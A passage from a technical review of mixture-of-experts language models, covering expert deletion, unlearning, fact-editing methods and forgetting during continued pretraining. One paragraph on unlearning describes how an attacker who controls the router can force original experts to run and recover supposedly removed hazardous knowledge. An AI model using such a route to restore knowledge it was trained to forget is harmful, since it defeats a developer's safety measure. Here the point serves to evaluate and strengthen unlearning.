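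A version of Monet trained on code gave clearer results. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of programming problems that the model solved at least once in 100 attempts.

| Language deleted | Experts blocked | Change in that language | Average change in the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 3.6% | −30.6 | −1.1 |
| C++ | 4.1% | −15.2 | −1.8 |
| Java | 5.2% | −20.4 | −1.8 |
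| JavaScript | 11.1% | −9.1 | −1.4 |
| Lua | 3.1% | −15.7 | −0.6 |
| PHP | 3.4% | −26.6 | −1.1 |

Each deletion also serves as a control for the others. Blocking the C++ experts removed slightly more of the model than blocking the Python experts, yet it lowered the Python score by only 3.5 points. Blocking the Java experts had the largest side effect, lowering the Python score by 5.3 points. The number of experts blocked is a poor predictor of how far a language's score falls, since JavaScript's score fell the least even though it lost the most experts.

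It is less clear what the model lost. In two published examples, the model without its Python experts answered Python problems with a shell script and C-style code. It may still have been able to solve the problems but not to stay in Python. Programming languages also differ in vocabulary and punctuation, which makes them easier to separate than subjects like law and history. Deleting law lowered accuracy on legal questions by only 0.8 points.

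Park and colleagues also removed experts whose routing scores rose with the toxicity of the text. When they blocked 4.1% of experts, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a toxic prompt was toxic fell from 93% to 77%, and the average benchmark score did not change. Blocking 14.4% lowered the chance to 56%, so the toxic behavior depended on many experts. It also reduced general ability somewhat, lowering the benchmark average from 47.8% to 46.7%.

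### Factorized experts and single classes

Oldfield, Georgopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Multilinear Mixture of Experts*, took another route to large numbers of experts. Their layer blends all its experts,

y = Σₙ aₙ Wₙ z

where z is the layer's input, Wₙ is expert n's weight matrix and aₙ is its share of the blend, which can be exactly zero. They never store the matrices. Each one is a different weighted sum of the same R simple matrices,

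Wₙ = Σᵣ uₙᵣ pᵣ qᵣᵀ

where pᵣ and qᵣ are vectors that all experts share and uₙᵣ is expert n's own weight for piece r. With N experts, I inputs and O outputs, this takes R(N + I + O) numbers instead of N × I × O. For 1,024 experts, 768 inputs, 1,000 outputs and R = 512, that is about 1.4 million instead of 786 million.

This makes it easy to delete an expert by leaving its term out of the sum. But if training an expert changes the shared vectors, it changes other experts too.

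They tested deletion in image classifiers with 1,000 classes. For each expert n, they set Wₙ to zero and computed the share of each class's accuracy that disappeared. They scored the expert by

p = ‖d − e‖

where d lists those shares and e is 1 for the worst-hit class and 0 for all others. An expert whose removal wipes out one class and leaves the rest alone scores 0. If its removal also halves the accuracy of a second class, it scores 0.5. The average score fell steadily as the number of experts rose from 32 to 1,024.

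This is good evidence that more experts make the effects of deletion narrower, at least in a layer at or near the end of a classifier. But the score measures the strength of an effect as well as its narrowness. If removing an expert lowers accuracy on one class by 1% and does nothing else, the expert scores 0.99, which looks bad although the effect is perfectly narrow. The average also leaves out experts whose removal changed nothing. For language models with 124 million parameters, Oldfield and colleagues showed only examples of specialized experts, such as one for compound adjectives, and did not measure the effect of removing them.

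Oldfield and colleagues also used experts to correct a bias without deleting any. A classifier of celebrity photographs recognized the hair color of blond men only 40.9% of the time. They averaged the expert weights aₙ over training images of blond men, then raised each image's "blond" score in proportion to how closely its expert weights matched that average. Accuracy for blond men rose to 84.7%, while overall accuracy fell from 95.9% to 94.9%. A similar correction for apparent age raised accuracy for older women from 55.5% to 86.6% but lowered overall accuracy from 89.0% to 84.7%. Photographs of other people use some of the same experts, so the correction affects them too.

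### Removing experts from ordinary models

Ordinary MoE models have neither assigned data nor hundreds of thousands of experts, and the effect of removing experts depends heavily on the method. In *CartesianMoE*, Su, Wu and colleagues (2024) disabled the highest-scoring expert for every token and let the router choose from the rest. In a model with a shared expert and two routed experts per token, perplexity rose from 6.13 to 7,569. In three other ordinary designs, it reached between 84 and 3,095.

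The test disables every token's first-choice expert in all 12 MoE layers at once, so the result doesn't show that experts are irreplaceable. If the harm multiplied evenly across layers, each layer would account for a factor of about 1.8, which is serious but not catastrophic. The test also provides no evidence about subjects, because the disabled expert differs from token to token.

Su and colleagues proposed a design in which experts share more of what they learn. It splits each MoE layer into two successive sub-layers, so that each expert is a pair of smaller ones and shares a member with many other pairs. Disabling the top-choice expert in one sub-layer raised perplexity to only 27.7, compared with 3,095 in the same kind of test for a design with equally small experts in a single layer. Sharing thus made the model more robust to removal, but it is a drawback for editing because each expert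 has less knowledge of its own.

Pruning removes the same parts for all tokens, usually to save memory, and starts with those that seem to matter least. The damage is then much smaller. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, pruned single neurons inside the experts of six models. They scored each neuron by

I = ‖w‖ √(Σ (p(t) a(t))²), summed over the tokens t of sample texts

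where a(t) is the neuron's activity, p(t) is the router's weight for its expert (zero if the expert does not run) and w is the neuron's output vector. After they removed the quarter of neurons with the lowest totals across 11 domains, the models kept 91% to 98% of their original performance on average. With half the neurons gone, four models kept 83% to 88% and the other two kept 61% and 66%.

REAP is a published method that removes whole experts from a model. After it removed a quarter of the experts in the model GLM-4.7-Flash, the model reportedly kept 95.7% of its performance averaged over 13 tasks.

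Such robustness is hard to reconcile with a one-to-one match between experts and subjects. Suppose each of 128 experts were solely responsible for one of 128 equally common subjects. Removing any 32 of them would ruin the answers to a quarter of all questions. If the model instead keeps about 96% of its performance, there are two possible explanations. Other experts may be able to largely replace the missing ones, in which case deleting one expert does not delete a subject. Or the missing experts did little that the tests measured, though they may still have had narrow roles. For example, a model that lost the expert for Iranian provinces would hardly do worse on a general benchmark. The same caution applies to the rarely used tree nodes that Sedghi and colleagues pruned.

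An average score can also hide large losses on some tasks. The GLM model without a quarter of its experts kept only about 86% of its performance on question-answering tasks, but kept more on tasks that require longer answers. Qwen3-30B-A3B lost far more in one test where Zhou and colleagues removed half its neurons. When they chose the neurons using samples from all 11 domains, the model solved 0.6% of the problems in HumanEval, a test of Python programming. When they used only samples from five domains of generated text, it solved 63.4%. Both versions were the same size, so the difference came from which neurons were removed.

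Neurons in these models therefore do specialize, but the specialized neurons are not grouped exactly by expert. Zhou and colleagues took the top 6.25% of neurons for each domain, such as medicine or code. Two samples from the same domain shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, while samples from different domains shared 15% to 24%. Some neurons were exclusive to one domain, meaning they were in the top group for that domain only. For each domain, 13% to 23% of the experts held a disproportionate number of its exclusive neurons, and together these experts held 66% to 83% of them. Deleting all of those experts for medicine would leave between a sixth and a third of its exclusive neurons in place, and would also remove neurons that other domains use.

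*What Gets Activated* (2026) distinguishes an expert's association with a subject from its influence on the output. It uses entropy to find "domain" experts, which are used mostly in particular domains, and estimated causal effect to find "driver" experts, which strongly influence the output. Tokens at the beginning of a sentence are more likely to activate driver experts. Changing the weights of both kinds improved accuracy in all three models and all three domains tested. These gains show that the experts matter, but not that they can be removed without side effects. For example, the expert whose removal does the most harm on medical text may be a driver that every subject needs. The classification also depends on thresholds that the researchers had to choose.

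### Knowledge that survives unlearning

Developers who want a model to forget something, such as instructions for making a weapon, often train it further instead of deleting parts of it. This training, called unlearning, is typically designed to make the unwanted answers less likely while preserving the model's performance on other text. Suppose one expert in an MoE model holds the unwanted facts, and its router score on questions about them is 0.3 higher than the next expert's. Training can lower the loss by changing the scores until another expert runs, without altering the facts stored in the first one.

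Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues called this effect expert selection shift in *SEUF* (2024). The experts that hold the knowledge stop running on the relevant questions, and less relevant ones take their place. Unlearning then changes these other experts, which damages unrelated abilities. The original experts may still hold the knowledge even when the model no longer answers the questions. *GRIP* (2026) points out that this is a security risk, because anyone who can control the router can force those experts to run again and recover the knowledge.

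The two papers recommend different remedies. Zhuang and colleagues ran more than 100,000 tokens of the unwanted material through the model, ranked the experts by router score, and trained only the top one to forget the material. This worked better than training several experts, whether in the same layer or across layers. Including shared experts was especially harmful. Training the top expert and four shared experts reduced general ability more than training the top six routed experts in the same layer.

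*GRIP* argues that changing a single expert leaves hazardous knowledge in the other experts that originally handled the same questions. Its method restricts how the router can change, so training has to alter all the experts in use. The disagreement is partly about the goal. Editing one expert can be enough to change the model's answers with little collateral damage, but protecting against an attacker requires removing the knowledge wherever it is stored. To check that the knowledge is gone, a tester has to repeat the questions after unlearning while forcing the model to use its original experts.

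## Writing new facts into chosen parts

Deleting an expert can remove an ability, but correcting a fact means replacing one answer with another. Researchers developed most methods for correcting facts on dense models, which have no router to indicate where to make the change.

### A feedforward matrix as a store of facts

Many editing methods treat a feedforward layer's output matrix W, whose columns are the hidden neurons' output vectors, as a store of key-value pairs. The key k is the vector of the hidden neurons' activities, and the value is the layer's output, Wk. The key encodes a subject and a relation, such as the latest Olympic Games and where they took place, and the value encodes the answer, such as Paris. To edit a fact, these methods change W so that the same key produces a different value.

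To find the new value, the software freezes the model's weights and adjusts the layer's output vector until the model favors the new answer. The smallest change to W that then maps the key k₁ to the new value v₁ is

Δ = (v₁ − Wk₁) k₁ᵀ / (k₁ᵀ k₁)

This also changes the output for every other key that is not perpendicular to k₁. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, added a step to protect other facts. They collected the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and looked for directions in which these keys have almost no content, called their null space. A matrix P keeps only the part of a vector that lies along those directions. The method adds ΔP to W instead of Δ, and chooses it to minimize

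‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔP Kₚ‖²

where K₁ and V₁ hold the new keys and values, and Kₚ holds the keys of earlier edits. The first term fits the new facts, the second keeps the update small, and the third protects the earlier edits.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and a single output number, with W = (2, 1). A preserved key (1, 0) gives 2, and the key to edit, (1, 1), gives 3 but should give 5. The smallest change that corrects the edited key is Δ = (1, 1), which makes W = (3, 2), but the preserved key then gives 3 instead of 2. The projection allows changes only along the second coordinate, where the preserved key is zero. If we ignore the penalty on the update's size, the update becomes (0, 2) and W becomes (2, 3). The edited key then gives 5 and the preserved key still gives 2.

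The protection causes more problems when the key to edit is similar to a protected key. If the key to edit were (1, 0.1), raising its output by 2 would require an update of (0, 20), which would change the output for an unprotected key such as (0, 1) by 20. If the key to edit were (1, 0), the projection would prevent any change to its output.

The projection gives a dense layer some of the protection that separate parts provide, even though all its inputs use the same neurons. Precise editing therefore does not require a network divided by region.

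### How far the protection reaches

Fang and colleagues tested the method on two standard collections of edits, CounterFact and ZsRE. CounterFact edits replace true facts with false ones, such as that Google owns Bing Videos. An edit succeeds if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. The locality questions are about similar subjects with the same true answer, such as who owns OneDrive. In ZsRE, an edit succeeds if the model's top prediction is correct, and the locality questions are usually about unrelated subjects.

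After 2,000 edits to CounterFact facts in Llama 3 8B, the edits succeeded 98.9% of the time, or 94.2% on reworded prompts, but locality fell from 89.5% to 67.9%. The guarantee covers only keys like those in the Wikipedia sample, and only approximately, because the method treats small amounts of content along a direction as zero. The key for a question about OneDrive may be close to the edited key and still lie outside the protected directions.

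In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) obtained nearly the same scores as the original paper, then continued to 10,000 edits. At 5,000 edits, success on CounterFact was 48% to 49% in all four models they tested, which is about chance level. By 10,000 edits it was back at 98% in GPT-J, but they could not tell whether the recovery was real or an artifact of the evaluation. The edited models also often generated incoherent text, even when the three main scores were high. Suresh and Hariharan did not establish whether the edits or the published code caused this.

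### Why experts complicate an edit

In an MoE layer, every expert has its own matrix Wₙ and computes its own key kₙ from the same hidden state. The output is

v = Σ gₙ Wₙ kₙ, summed over the chosen experts n

where gₙ is the router's weight for expert n. Suppose a question uses two experts with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and the layer's output has to rise by 1. An edit to the first expert alone must raise that expert's output by 1.67. If a rewording gives this expert a weight of 0.3, and its key is the same, the layer's output rises by only 0.5.

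Editing all the experts together takes a lot of computation. With 128 experts of 1,000 neurons each, the direct solution requires inverting a matrix with 128,000 rows. Inversion time grows with the cube of the number of rows, so this takes about 16,000 times as long as inverting a separate 1,000-row matrix for each expert.

An edit also changes the hidden states that later routers receive, so it can alter a token's path through layers that nobody edited.

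### Solving for one expert at a time

Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MoEEdit*, designed a method to deal with all three difficulties. It finds the desired output vector for each new fact as in a dense model. Then it computes a separate projection Pₙ for each expert from the keys that the expert produces on 100,000 samples. The updates minimize

Σᵢ ‖Σₙ gᵢₙ (Wₙ + ΔₙPₙ) kᵢₙ − vᵢ‖² + λ Σₙ ‖Δₙ‖²

where i runs over the new facts, vᵢ is the desired output for fact i, and λ penalizes large updates. To avoid the huge matrix, the method visits the experts in random order. For each one, it holds the others fixed, works out the error they leave, and solves a small least-squares problem for that expert alone. It repeats this over several passes, four for Qwen3-30B-A3B and ten for GPT-OSS-20B.

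In the example with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, if both projected keys have length one and λ is 0.1, the first pass raises the first expert's output by 1.30 and the second's by 0.33. Further passes change these increases to 0.97 and 0.65, which are in proportion to the router's weights. Multiplied by those weights, the increases add up to 0.84, which is less than the required change of 1 because of the penalty.

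The method therefore spreads each fact over all the experts that process its question, in five layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. If each question used 8 of a layer's 128 experts at random, a batch of 50 edits would alter about 96% of the experts in that layer. The projection provides most of the protection for other facts, as it does in a dense model, and the unchanged experts provide much less.

Gu and colleagues measured routing stability by

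RS = |S_before ∩ S_after| / |S_before ∪ S_after|

where the two sets are the experts chosen for a token before and after the edits. If one of eight experts changes, the sets share seven experts out of nine, so RS is 0.78. After 1,000 CounterFact edits to Qwen3-30B-A3B, RS averaged 0.87 to 0.90 in the layers above the edits, which corresponds to about half an expert replaced per token. Without the projection it was about 0.73. With ordinary fine-tuning it was 0.24 to 0.31, or about five of the eight experts replaced.

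RS was only slightly higher on 1,000 unedited facts than on the edited ones. The routing of the unedited facts still changed, so the projection did not fully shield them. It seems to make the edits gentler for all inputs.

The scores before and after 1,000 edits were as follows.

| Model and test | Success | Success on rewordings | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, CounterFact | 13.3% → 99.3% | 15.1% → 94.1% | 84.5% → 81.0% |
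| Qwen3-30B-A3B, ZsRE | 41.3% → 84.5% | 40.5% → 78.0% | 40.9% → 42.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, CounterFact | 11.8% → 95.9% | 14.7% → 44.1% | 84.5% → 81.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, ZsRE | 33.2% → 81.7% | 32.1% → 68.4% | 28.0% → 32.6% |

Locality on CounterFact is the most impressive result, because the questions that test it are close to the edited facts and the other methods tested on Qwen3-30B-A3B lowered locality to between 41% and 71%. The ZsRE locality scores are less informative, since even the unedited models agreed with the reference answers less than half the time.

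After MoEEdit changed facts in GPT-OSS-20B, the model still favored the old answer on more than half of the CounterFact rewordings. Fine-tuning scored higher, at 58.4%, a lead that Gu and colleagues call slight. They compared MoEEdit with two kinds of fine-tuning and two other editors, but not with direct adaptations of the strongest methods for dense models, such as AlphaEdit.

### A faster solution

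*Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates* presents a quicker method, MoTE. It uses an algebraic identity to solve for all experts at once. This requires inverting a matrix with one row per edit in the batch, so 50 edits need only a 50 × 50 matrix. MoTE solves only for the last of the edited layers and passes scaled-down versions of the solution to the earlier ones.

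Used alone, this shortcut made edits carry over to rewordings less well in both Qwen models. MoTE therefore also requires the experts' updates to share a common structure. It stacks the experts' matrices into a three-dimensional block of numbers, a tensor, and extracts the main patterns along each dimension. Expert n's update must then have the form

Δₙ = U_out (Σₐ uₙₐ Gₐ) U_inᵀ

where U_out and U_in hold the main output and input patterns, the small matrices Gₐ are common to all experts, and uₙₐ is expert n's fixed weight for matrix a. Only the matrices Gₐ have to be found for each batch. The results for 1,000 CounterFact edits were as follows, with times that exclude the search for the desired output vectors.

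| Model | Method | Success | Success on rewordings | Locality | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | MoEEdit | 97.9% | 86.5% | 83.5% | 477 |
| | Shortcut alone | 94.8% | 69.7% | 83.7% | 82 |
| | MoTE | 97.0% | 82.6% | 79.6% | 77 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | MoEEdit | 96.9% | 38.8% | 80.9% | 469 |
| | Shortcut alone | 89.3% | 40.6% | 81.7% | 101 |
| | MoTE | 94.6% | 37.6% | 81.9% | 89 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | MoEEdit | 93.4% | 78.6% | 77.8% | 717 |
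| | Shortcut alone | 82.3% | 54.4% | 81.3% | 121 |
| | MoTE | 89.2% | 68.4% | 75.3% | 113 |

Most of the speedup comes from the shortcut. In the two Qwen models, the shared structure helps edits carry over to rewordings but makes them somewhat less local. This is a reason to doubt that treating experts as independent stores of facts gives the best edits.

The new runs of MoEEdit confirm its high success on CounterFact, but some other scores are lower than Gu and colleagues reported. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, success on rewordings was 86.5% rather than the reported 94.1%, and success on ZsRE was 75.3% rather than 84.5%. On GPT-OSS-20B, success on ZsRE was 68.4% rather than 81.7%. Success on rewordings was again weak on GPT-OSS-20B, and neither paper explains why.

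MoTE disturbed the routing more than MoEEdit did, with RS between 0.60 and 0.74 on Qwen3-30B-A3B, but its edit scores were only a few points lower. Stable routing may therefore matter less than Gu and colleagues suggest. The projection seems essential, at least for MoTE. Without it, all three scores were close to 50% in all three models, about what a random choice between the old and new answers would give.

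### Easier to edit, or only possible to edit

Neither paper compares an MoE model with a matched dense one, so neither tests Gu and colleagues' argument that MoE models are substantially harder to edit because of the computation required, the coupling between experts and the changes in routing.

The closest available comparison is Qwen2.5-3B, a dense model with about as many parameters as Qwen3-30B-A3B uses per token. Suresh and Hariharan edited it with AlphaEdit. After 2,000 CounterFact edits, it scored 99.8% for success and 88.8% on rewordings, and its locality fell from 84.0% to 80.0%. These figures are close to the two sets of MoEEdit results after 1,000 edits. On ZsRE, the dense model did better, with 96.8% for success and 90.0% on rewordings.

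The published scores show no advantage for MoE models, but they don't prove that dense models are easier to edit, because the models differ in generation, total size and training. Other details of the architecture can matter more than the division into experts. For example, AlphaEdit failed on two dense models, Phi-3 and Gemma 2. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that Phi-3's combined weight matrices caused the method to use the wrong keys, and that Gemma 2 rescales the feedforward layer's output in a way the method doesn't account for.

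A fair test would make the same edits in a dense model and an MoE model of similar ability. It would also include edits to only the top-scoring expert, because editing every active expert cannot show whether editing one is enough.

### Where a fact is stored and where to change it

Choosing one part to edit seems to require knowing which part stores the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this assumption on the layers of GPT-J, a dense model with six billion parameters. They located facts by causal tracing, a method that adds noise to the subject of a sentence and then restores the original outputs of a few feedforward layers. In one example, the model gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the location of the Space Needle, which fell to 0.001 when noise was added to the subject. If restoring some layers raised the probability to 0.462,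 those layers would have a tracing effect of one half, because they recovered half of the lost probability.

Hase and colleagues edited 652 facts that the model knew, each separately at nine layers, and checked whether edits worked better in layers with larger tracing effects. At layer 6, the usual place to edit, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most other layers it was near zero. Layer choice alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

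Part of this could be a ceiling effect. Average success was above 96% in every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation to explain. But the result also held with other editing methods, where the choice of layer explained much less of the variation. Hase and colleagues also tried erasing and strengthening facts, and the tracing effect never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation. They suggest that many layers could hold a given fact, so an edit in one layer can override what another has stored.

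Only some later work takes this finding into account. *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022), which presents another editing method, cites it in a revised version as evidence that methods for choosing parameters are unreliable. But Gu and colleagues still describe causal tracing as the usual first step and recommend the layer with the largest effect.

The finding suggests that an editor may not need to find where a fact is stored. It may be enough to edit a part that the question and its rewordings all pass through. The finding also means that a successful edit is poor evidence that the edited expert held the original fact. But the experiments compared layers rather than experts, so the choice of expert may still matter.

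### Regions made for the edit

Some methods leave the original model unchanged and add a new part for the corrections, along with a rule for which inputs use it. These methods are the most direct test of matching parts to input regions, because the region exists only for the edit.

In *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022) introduced SERAC, which stores each correction as text. A classifier estimates the probability that a new question falls within the scope of each stored correction. If the highest probability is at least one half, a small second model answers, using the question and that correction as input. Otherwise the original model answers, exactly as it did before the corrections were stored.

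With ten corrections at a time, SERAC answered 98.6% of ordinary rewordings correctly and changed 0.9% of the answers to unrelated questions. A harder test included unrelated questions with similar wording, as well as questions whose answers follow from a correction. For example, after a correction that Boris Johnson is the British prime minister, the system should also correctly answer which country Johnson leads. On this test, success fell to 91.3%, and 2.8% of the unrelated answers changed.

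Most errors came from deciding which inputs fell inside the region. On the hard questions that a correction should affect, the classifier was right 85.5% of the time, while the second model gave the correct answer 98.7% of the time. In a fact-checking test, the classifier correctly rejected only 70.6% of the hard unrelated claims. Mitchell and colleagues note that two sentences that differ only in a number, such as 105,000 deaths and 111,000 deaths, are hard to tell apart after each is compressed into one vector. A classifier that processed both texts together reduced unwanted changes in the fact-checking test from 24.7% to 7.4%. An MoE router is closer to the weaker classifier, since it compares each token's vector with a fixed vector for each expert.

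GRACE, a method by Hartvigsen and colleagues, defines its regions by distance. When a model makes an error, GRACE stores the hidden state at a chosen layer as a key and learns a replacement for that layer's output that leads to the right answer. Each key has a radius. If a new input's hidden state falls within the radius of its nearest key, GRACE uses the stored replacement as the layer's output. Otherwise, the layer works as before.

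The radii change as corrections accumulate. Suppose a key has a radius of 3, and a new correction, which would also start with a radius of 3, is 4 away from that key. If both corrections have the same answer, GRACE increases the key's radius to 6, which covers the new input. If the answers differ, it adds a second key and sets both radii to 2, so their regions touch but don't overlap.

After 1,000 corrections to a small question-answering model, GRACE scored 0.96 on the corrected questions and 0.69 on the model's original test questions, down from 0.72 before editing. Fine-tuning scored 0.82 and 0.56 on the same two sets. GRACE needed only 137 keys because many corrections shared a region. Developers can inspect a key or delete it to undo a correction, much as a data owner can withdraw an expert from FlexOlmo.

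GRACE handles rewordings poorly in larger models. *WISE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested it on Llama 2 7B with ZsRE. After one edit, it scored 0.99 for success, 1.00 for locality and only 0.36 on rewordings. After 1,000 edits, the scores were 0.93, 1.00 and 0.08. GRACE's rule for conflicting answers probably contributes to the decline, because it can shrink a region each time a nearby correction has a different answer.

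A larger radius would not solve the problem by itself. *Model Editing for LLMs4Code* (2024) measured distances between hidden states in CodeLlama, a model for writing programs. The distances from an edited request to its rewordings overlapped heavily with the distances to unrelated requests. For example, if the rewordings lie at distances of 2, 4, 6 and 8, and unrelated requests at 5, 7 and 9, a radius of 4.5 catches half of the rewordings and nothing else, while a radius of 8.5 catches all of them along with two unrelated requests. Hartvigsen and colleagues found the same trade-off, which also depended on the layer, because rewordings lie closer together in some layers than in others.

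A learned boundary can do better. WISE copies one feedforward matrix, W, and writes corrections only into the copy, W′. An input with neuron activities a uses the copy if

‖a(W′ − W)‖ > ε

Training makes this quantity large for edited questions and small for unrelated ones, and ε is the smallest value among the edited questions. After 1,000 edits to Llama 2 7B, WISE scored 1.00 on locality and 0.72 on rewordings, where GRACE scored 0.08. WISE scored only 0.77 on the edited questions themselves, perhaps because so many corrections share one matrix. Perfect locality scores are easier to reach than they look, because ZsRE's unrelated questions are easy to tell apart from the edits. In one example from Gu and colleagues, the edit is about where a person went to university and the unrelated question is about the cast of a war film.

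These methods confirm that a separate part can contain an edit, as the mathematics predicts for hard routing. It is harder to draw a boundary that includes every rewording of a question but excludes similar questions. A fast feedforward layer learns its boundaries during training, before anyone knows which facts will need correcting. In a layer with 32 evenly used leaves, an edit to one leaf could affect about 3% of all inputs, most of them unrelated to the fact. An editor could protect those unrelated inputs by projecting the update away from their keys, as MoEEdit does within each expert. Any rewording that reached a different leaf would still need an edit there.

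## Training on new data: forgetting and the need for replay

A trainer usually can't predict which parts of a network a large body of new text will change, whereas an editor starts from a particular wrong answer. Testing the 2023 claim here requires measuring how much a divided network forgets compared with a dense one, and how much old data the trainer must replay to keep its forgetting low.

### The same new text in dense and divided models

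Chu, Pai and Ma (2026), in *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning*, continued training three language models on four kinds of new text: books, mathematical web pages, program code and German. Their dense model has 1.1 billion parameters. Their MoE model stores 2.4 billion parameters and uses about 500 million of them per token, running 3 of the 24 experts in each layer. The third, NESTOR, is their own design and also divides the attention layers. It has eight "columns", each with its own attention and experts, and a router assigns each token to some of the columns for several layers at a time.

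Every run started from the same pretrained model and trained on 0.5 billion tokens of one kind of text. Chu and colleagues measured forgetting as the rise in loss on held-out web pages similar to the pretraining data. They then repeated the runs with replay, replacing about a quarter of the new tokens with old web text. The table gives the rise in loss on the held-out web pages.

| New text | Dense | MoE | NESTOR | Dense, 25% replay | MoE, 25% replay | NESTOR, 25% replay |
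|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 0.252 | 0.229 | 0.217 | 0.058 | 0.053 | 0.049 |
| Mathematics | 0.134 | 0.110 | 0.106 | 0.063 | 0.057 | 0.053 |
| Code | 0.385 | 0.296 | 0.294 | 0.106 | 0.091 | 0.088 |
| German | 0.494 | 0.410 | 0.398 | 0.120 | 0.102 | 0.101 |
| Average | 0.316 | 0.261 | 0.254 | 0.087 | 0.076 | 0.073 |

Without replay, the dense model forgot more than the MoE model on every kind of text, and 21% more on average. Loss on the new text fell by almost the same amount in all three models (0.732 to 0.735 on average), so learning less does not explain why the MoE model forgot less. The MoE model still forgot a lot, with its perplexity on old web text rising from 16.6 to 21.6, compared with 16.1 to 22.1 for the dense model.

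These models differ in more than their division into experts. Chu and colleagues picked a larger dense model so that all three would start with a similar loss. That makes the comparison fair in ability, but the dense model is also wider and deeper and stores less than half as many parameters. They froze the routers of the two divided models, while the whole dense model kept training. They ran each setting only once and did not include a dense model in which only a small random set of parameters could change. The gap between the dense and MoE models is large and consistent enough to take seriously, but its cause is uncertain. The 3% gap between NESTOR and the MoE model is much smaller, although it has the same sign in all eight comparisons.

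In a larger study, Thérien, Joseph and colleagues (*Continual Pre-training of MoEs*, 2025) took MoE models with more than two billion parameters, already trained on hundreds of billions of tokens, and continued training them on new data. Routing was surprisingly robust to the change, even without replay, and the MoE models kept their advantage over a dense model that used the same computation per token. These results are evidence against the worry that a learned router makes an MoE model forget more than a dense one, but they don't show that experts protect old knowledge by isolating it.

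### Fixed boundaries and moving inputs

Freezing a router fixes its boundaries, but the hidden states can still cross them as the rest of the model trains. In the runs by Chu and colleagues, the attention layers, the token embeddings and all the experts kept training. They ran the same held-out passages of the new kind of text through the MoE model before and after training. With the router frozen, the set of chosen experts in a layer changed for 21.7% of tokens, compared with 30.7% when the router trained too. Most of the rerouting would therefore have happened even with the router frozen, because the inputs moved. Even further training on ordinary web text changed 11% of the choices. All these figures were measured on the kind of text the model had just trained on, so the share of old text that changed experts could be lower or higher.

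In another test, Chu and colleagues rerouted each token to the experts that the router had chosen for a different token of the same text. This raised the loss by about 4.5 in the MoE model with 500 million active parameters, which multiplies perplexity by almost 90. The test is extreme, since nearly every token gets unsuitable experts in every layer, but it confirms that experts are not interchangeable.

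Chu and colleagues attribute part of the forgetting in MoE models to attention, which all tokens share. They support this with a proof about a one-layer network, where each input has a label for its general category, such as code, and new training uses data from only one category. In the ordinary MoE version, this training changes a shared attention matrix. The loss on another category then rises roughly with the square of the training time, and faster if the two categories depend on similar directions of the input. In the NESTOR version, each category has its own attention, so, as in the earlier argument about separate parts, training on code changes nothing that the other categories use.

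The proof predicts no forgetting in the other categories, but the real NESTOR model forgot only 3% less than the MoE model. Measurements in the same paper suggest why. Chu and colleagues calculated how much a routing decision reveals about which of five sources a token came from. Identifying the source would take 2.32 bits, but one choice of expert in the MoE model supplied 0.25 bits on average, and one choice of column in NESTOR only 0.05. The learned columns therefore don't correspond to kinds of text, although the proof assumes they do. Each token also uses at least three of the eight columns, and all eight in the last few layers.

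### How much replay a divided network needs

In these runs, replay helped the dense and MoE models almost equally. If experts protected old knowledge by themselves, it should have helped the MoE model less. Replacing a quarter of the new text with old text reduced forgetting by 73% in the dense model and 71% in the other two, and reduced all three models' gains on the new text by about 6%. With replay, the dense model finished with a slightly lower loss on old text than the MoE model (2.866 against 2.886) because it had started lower.

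The MoE model might still need slightly less replay than the dense model to keep forgetting at the same level. With 25% replay, forgetting was 0.087 in the dense model and 0.076 in the MoE model, down from 0.261 in the MoE model without replay. If the MoE model's forgetting fell in a straight line between its two values, it would reach 0.087 at 23.5% replay. If each extra percentage point of replay instead removed the same proportion of the remaining forgetting, it would reach 0.087 at about 22%. The saving could be larger if the first few percent of replay remove most of the forgetting, but measuring that would take runs with several amounts of replay.

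Chu and colleagues also tested ordinary replay, taking the old text from the general web collection without considering which experts it used. The mathematics suggests a stricter rule, rehearsing only old examples that share a part with the new data, but this would not reduce the amount of replay in their model. Their training sequences are 32,768 tokens long, and a sequence of that length will reach practically every expert in regular use.

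A trainer could use a softer rule and prefer old texts that rely heavily on the same experts as the new data. The routing records give this some support. On code and German, a third to a half of the experts in some layers received less than half the tokens they would get under an even split. The experts chosen for a token across 24 layers may also identify its source far better than the choice in one layer. A proper test would replay the same number of old tokens in each run and compare this rule with random selection and with selection by similar hidden states. Tokens with similar hidden states tend to go to similar experts, so selecting by hidden states might give the same benefit in a dense model.

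### Splitting the router's input

Chen and colleagues, who linked forgetting to experts that handle many combinations of features, also tested a remedy. They split each hidden state into slices and gave each slice its own router and experts, so the whole route no longer depends on a single combined vector. Each expert reads one slice and produces a full-length output, and the layer sums these outputs.

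The experiments did not use a pretrained MoE model. Chen and colleagues froze two dense models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-8B, and attached small trainable experts to their feedforward layers using LoRA. This widely used method leaves a weight matrix W as it is and adds a correction,

W′ = W + BA

where B and A are thin matrices. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns and the correction has rank 8, B and A together hold 16,000 numbers instead of a million. An expert here is one such pair of matrices, called an adapter. The pretrained weights cannot forget anything, since they never change, but the adapters can still spoil the answers.

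The models learned the eight tasks in the TRACE benchmark one after another. The tasks include judging the stance of Chinese posts, completing Python code and simplifying German news. Backward transfer is the average change in a task's score from just after the model learns it to the end of all training, so a more negative number means more forgetting.

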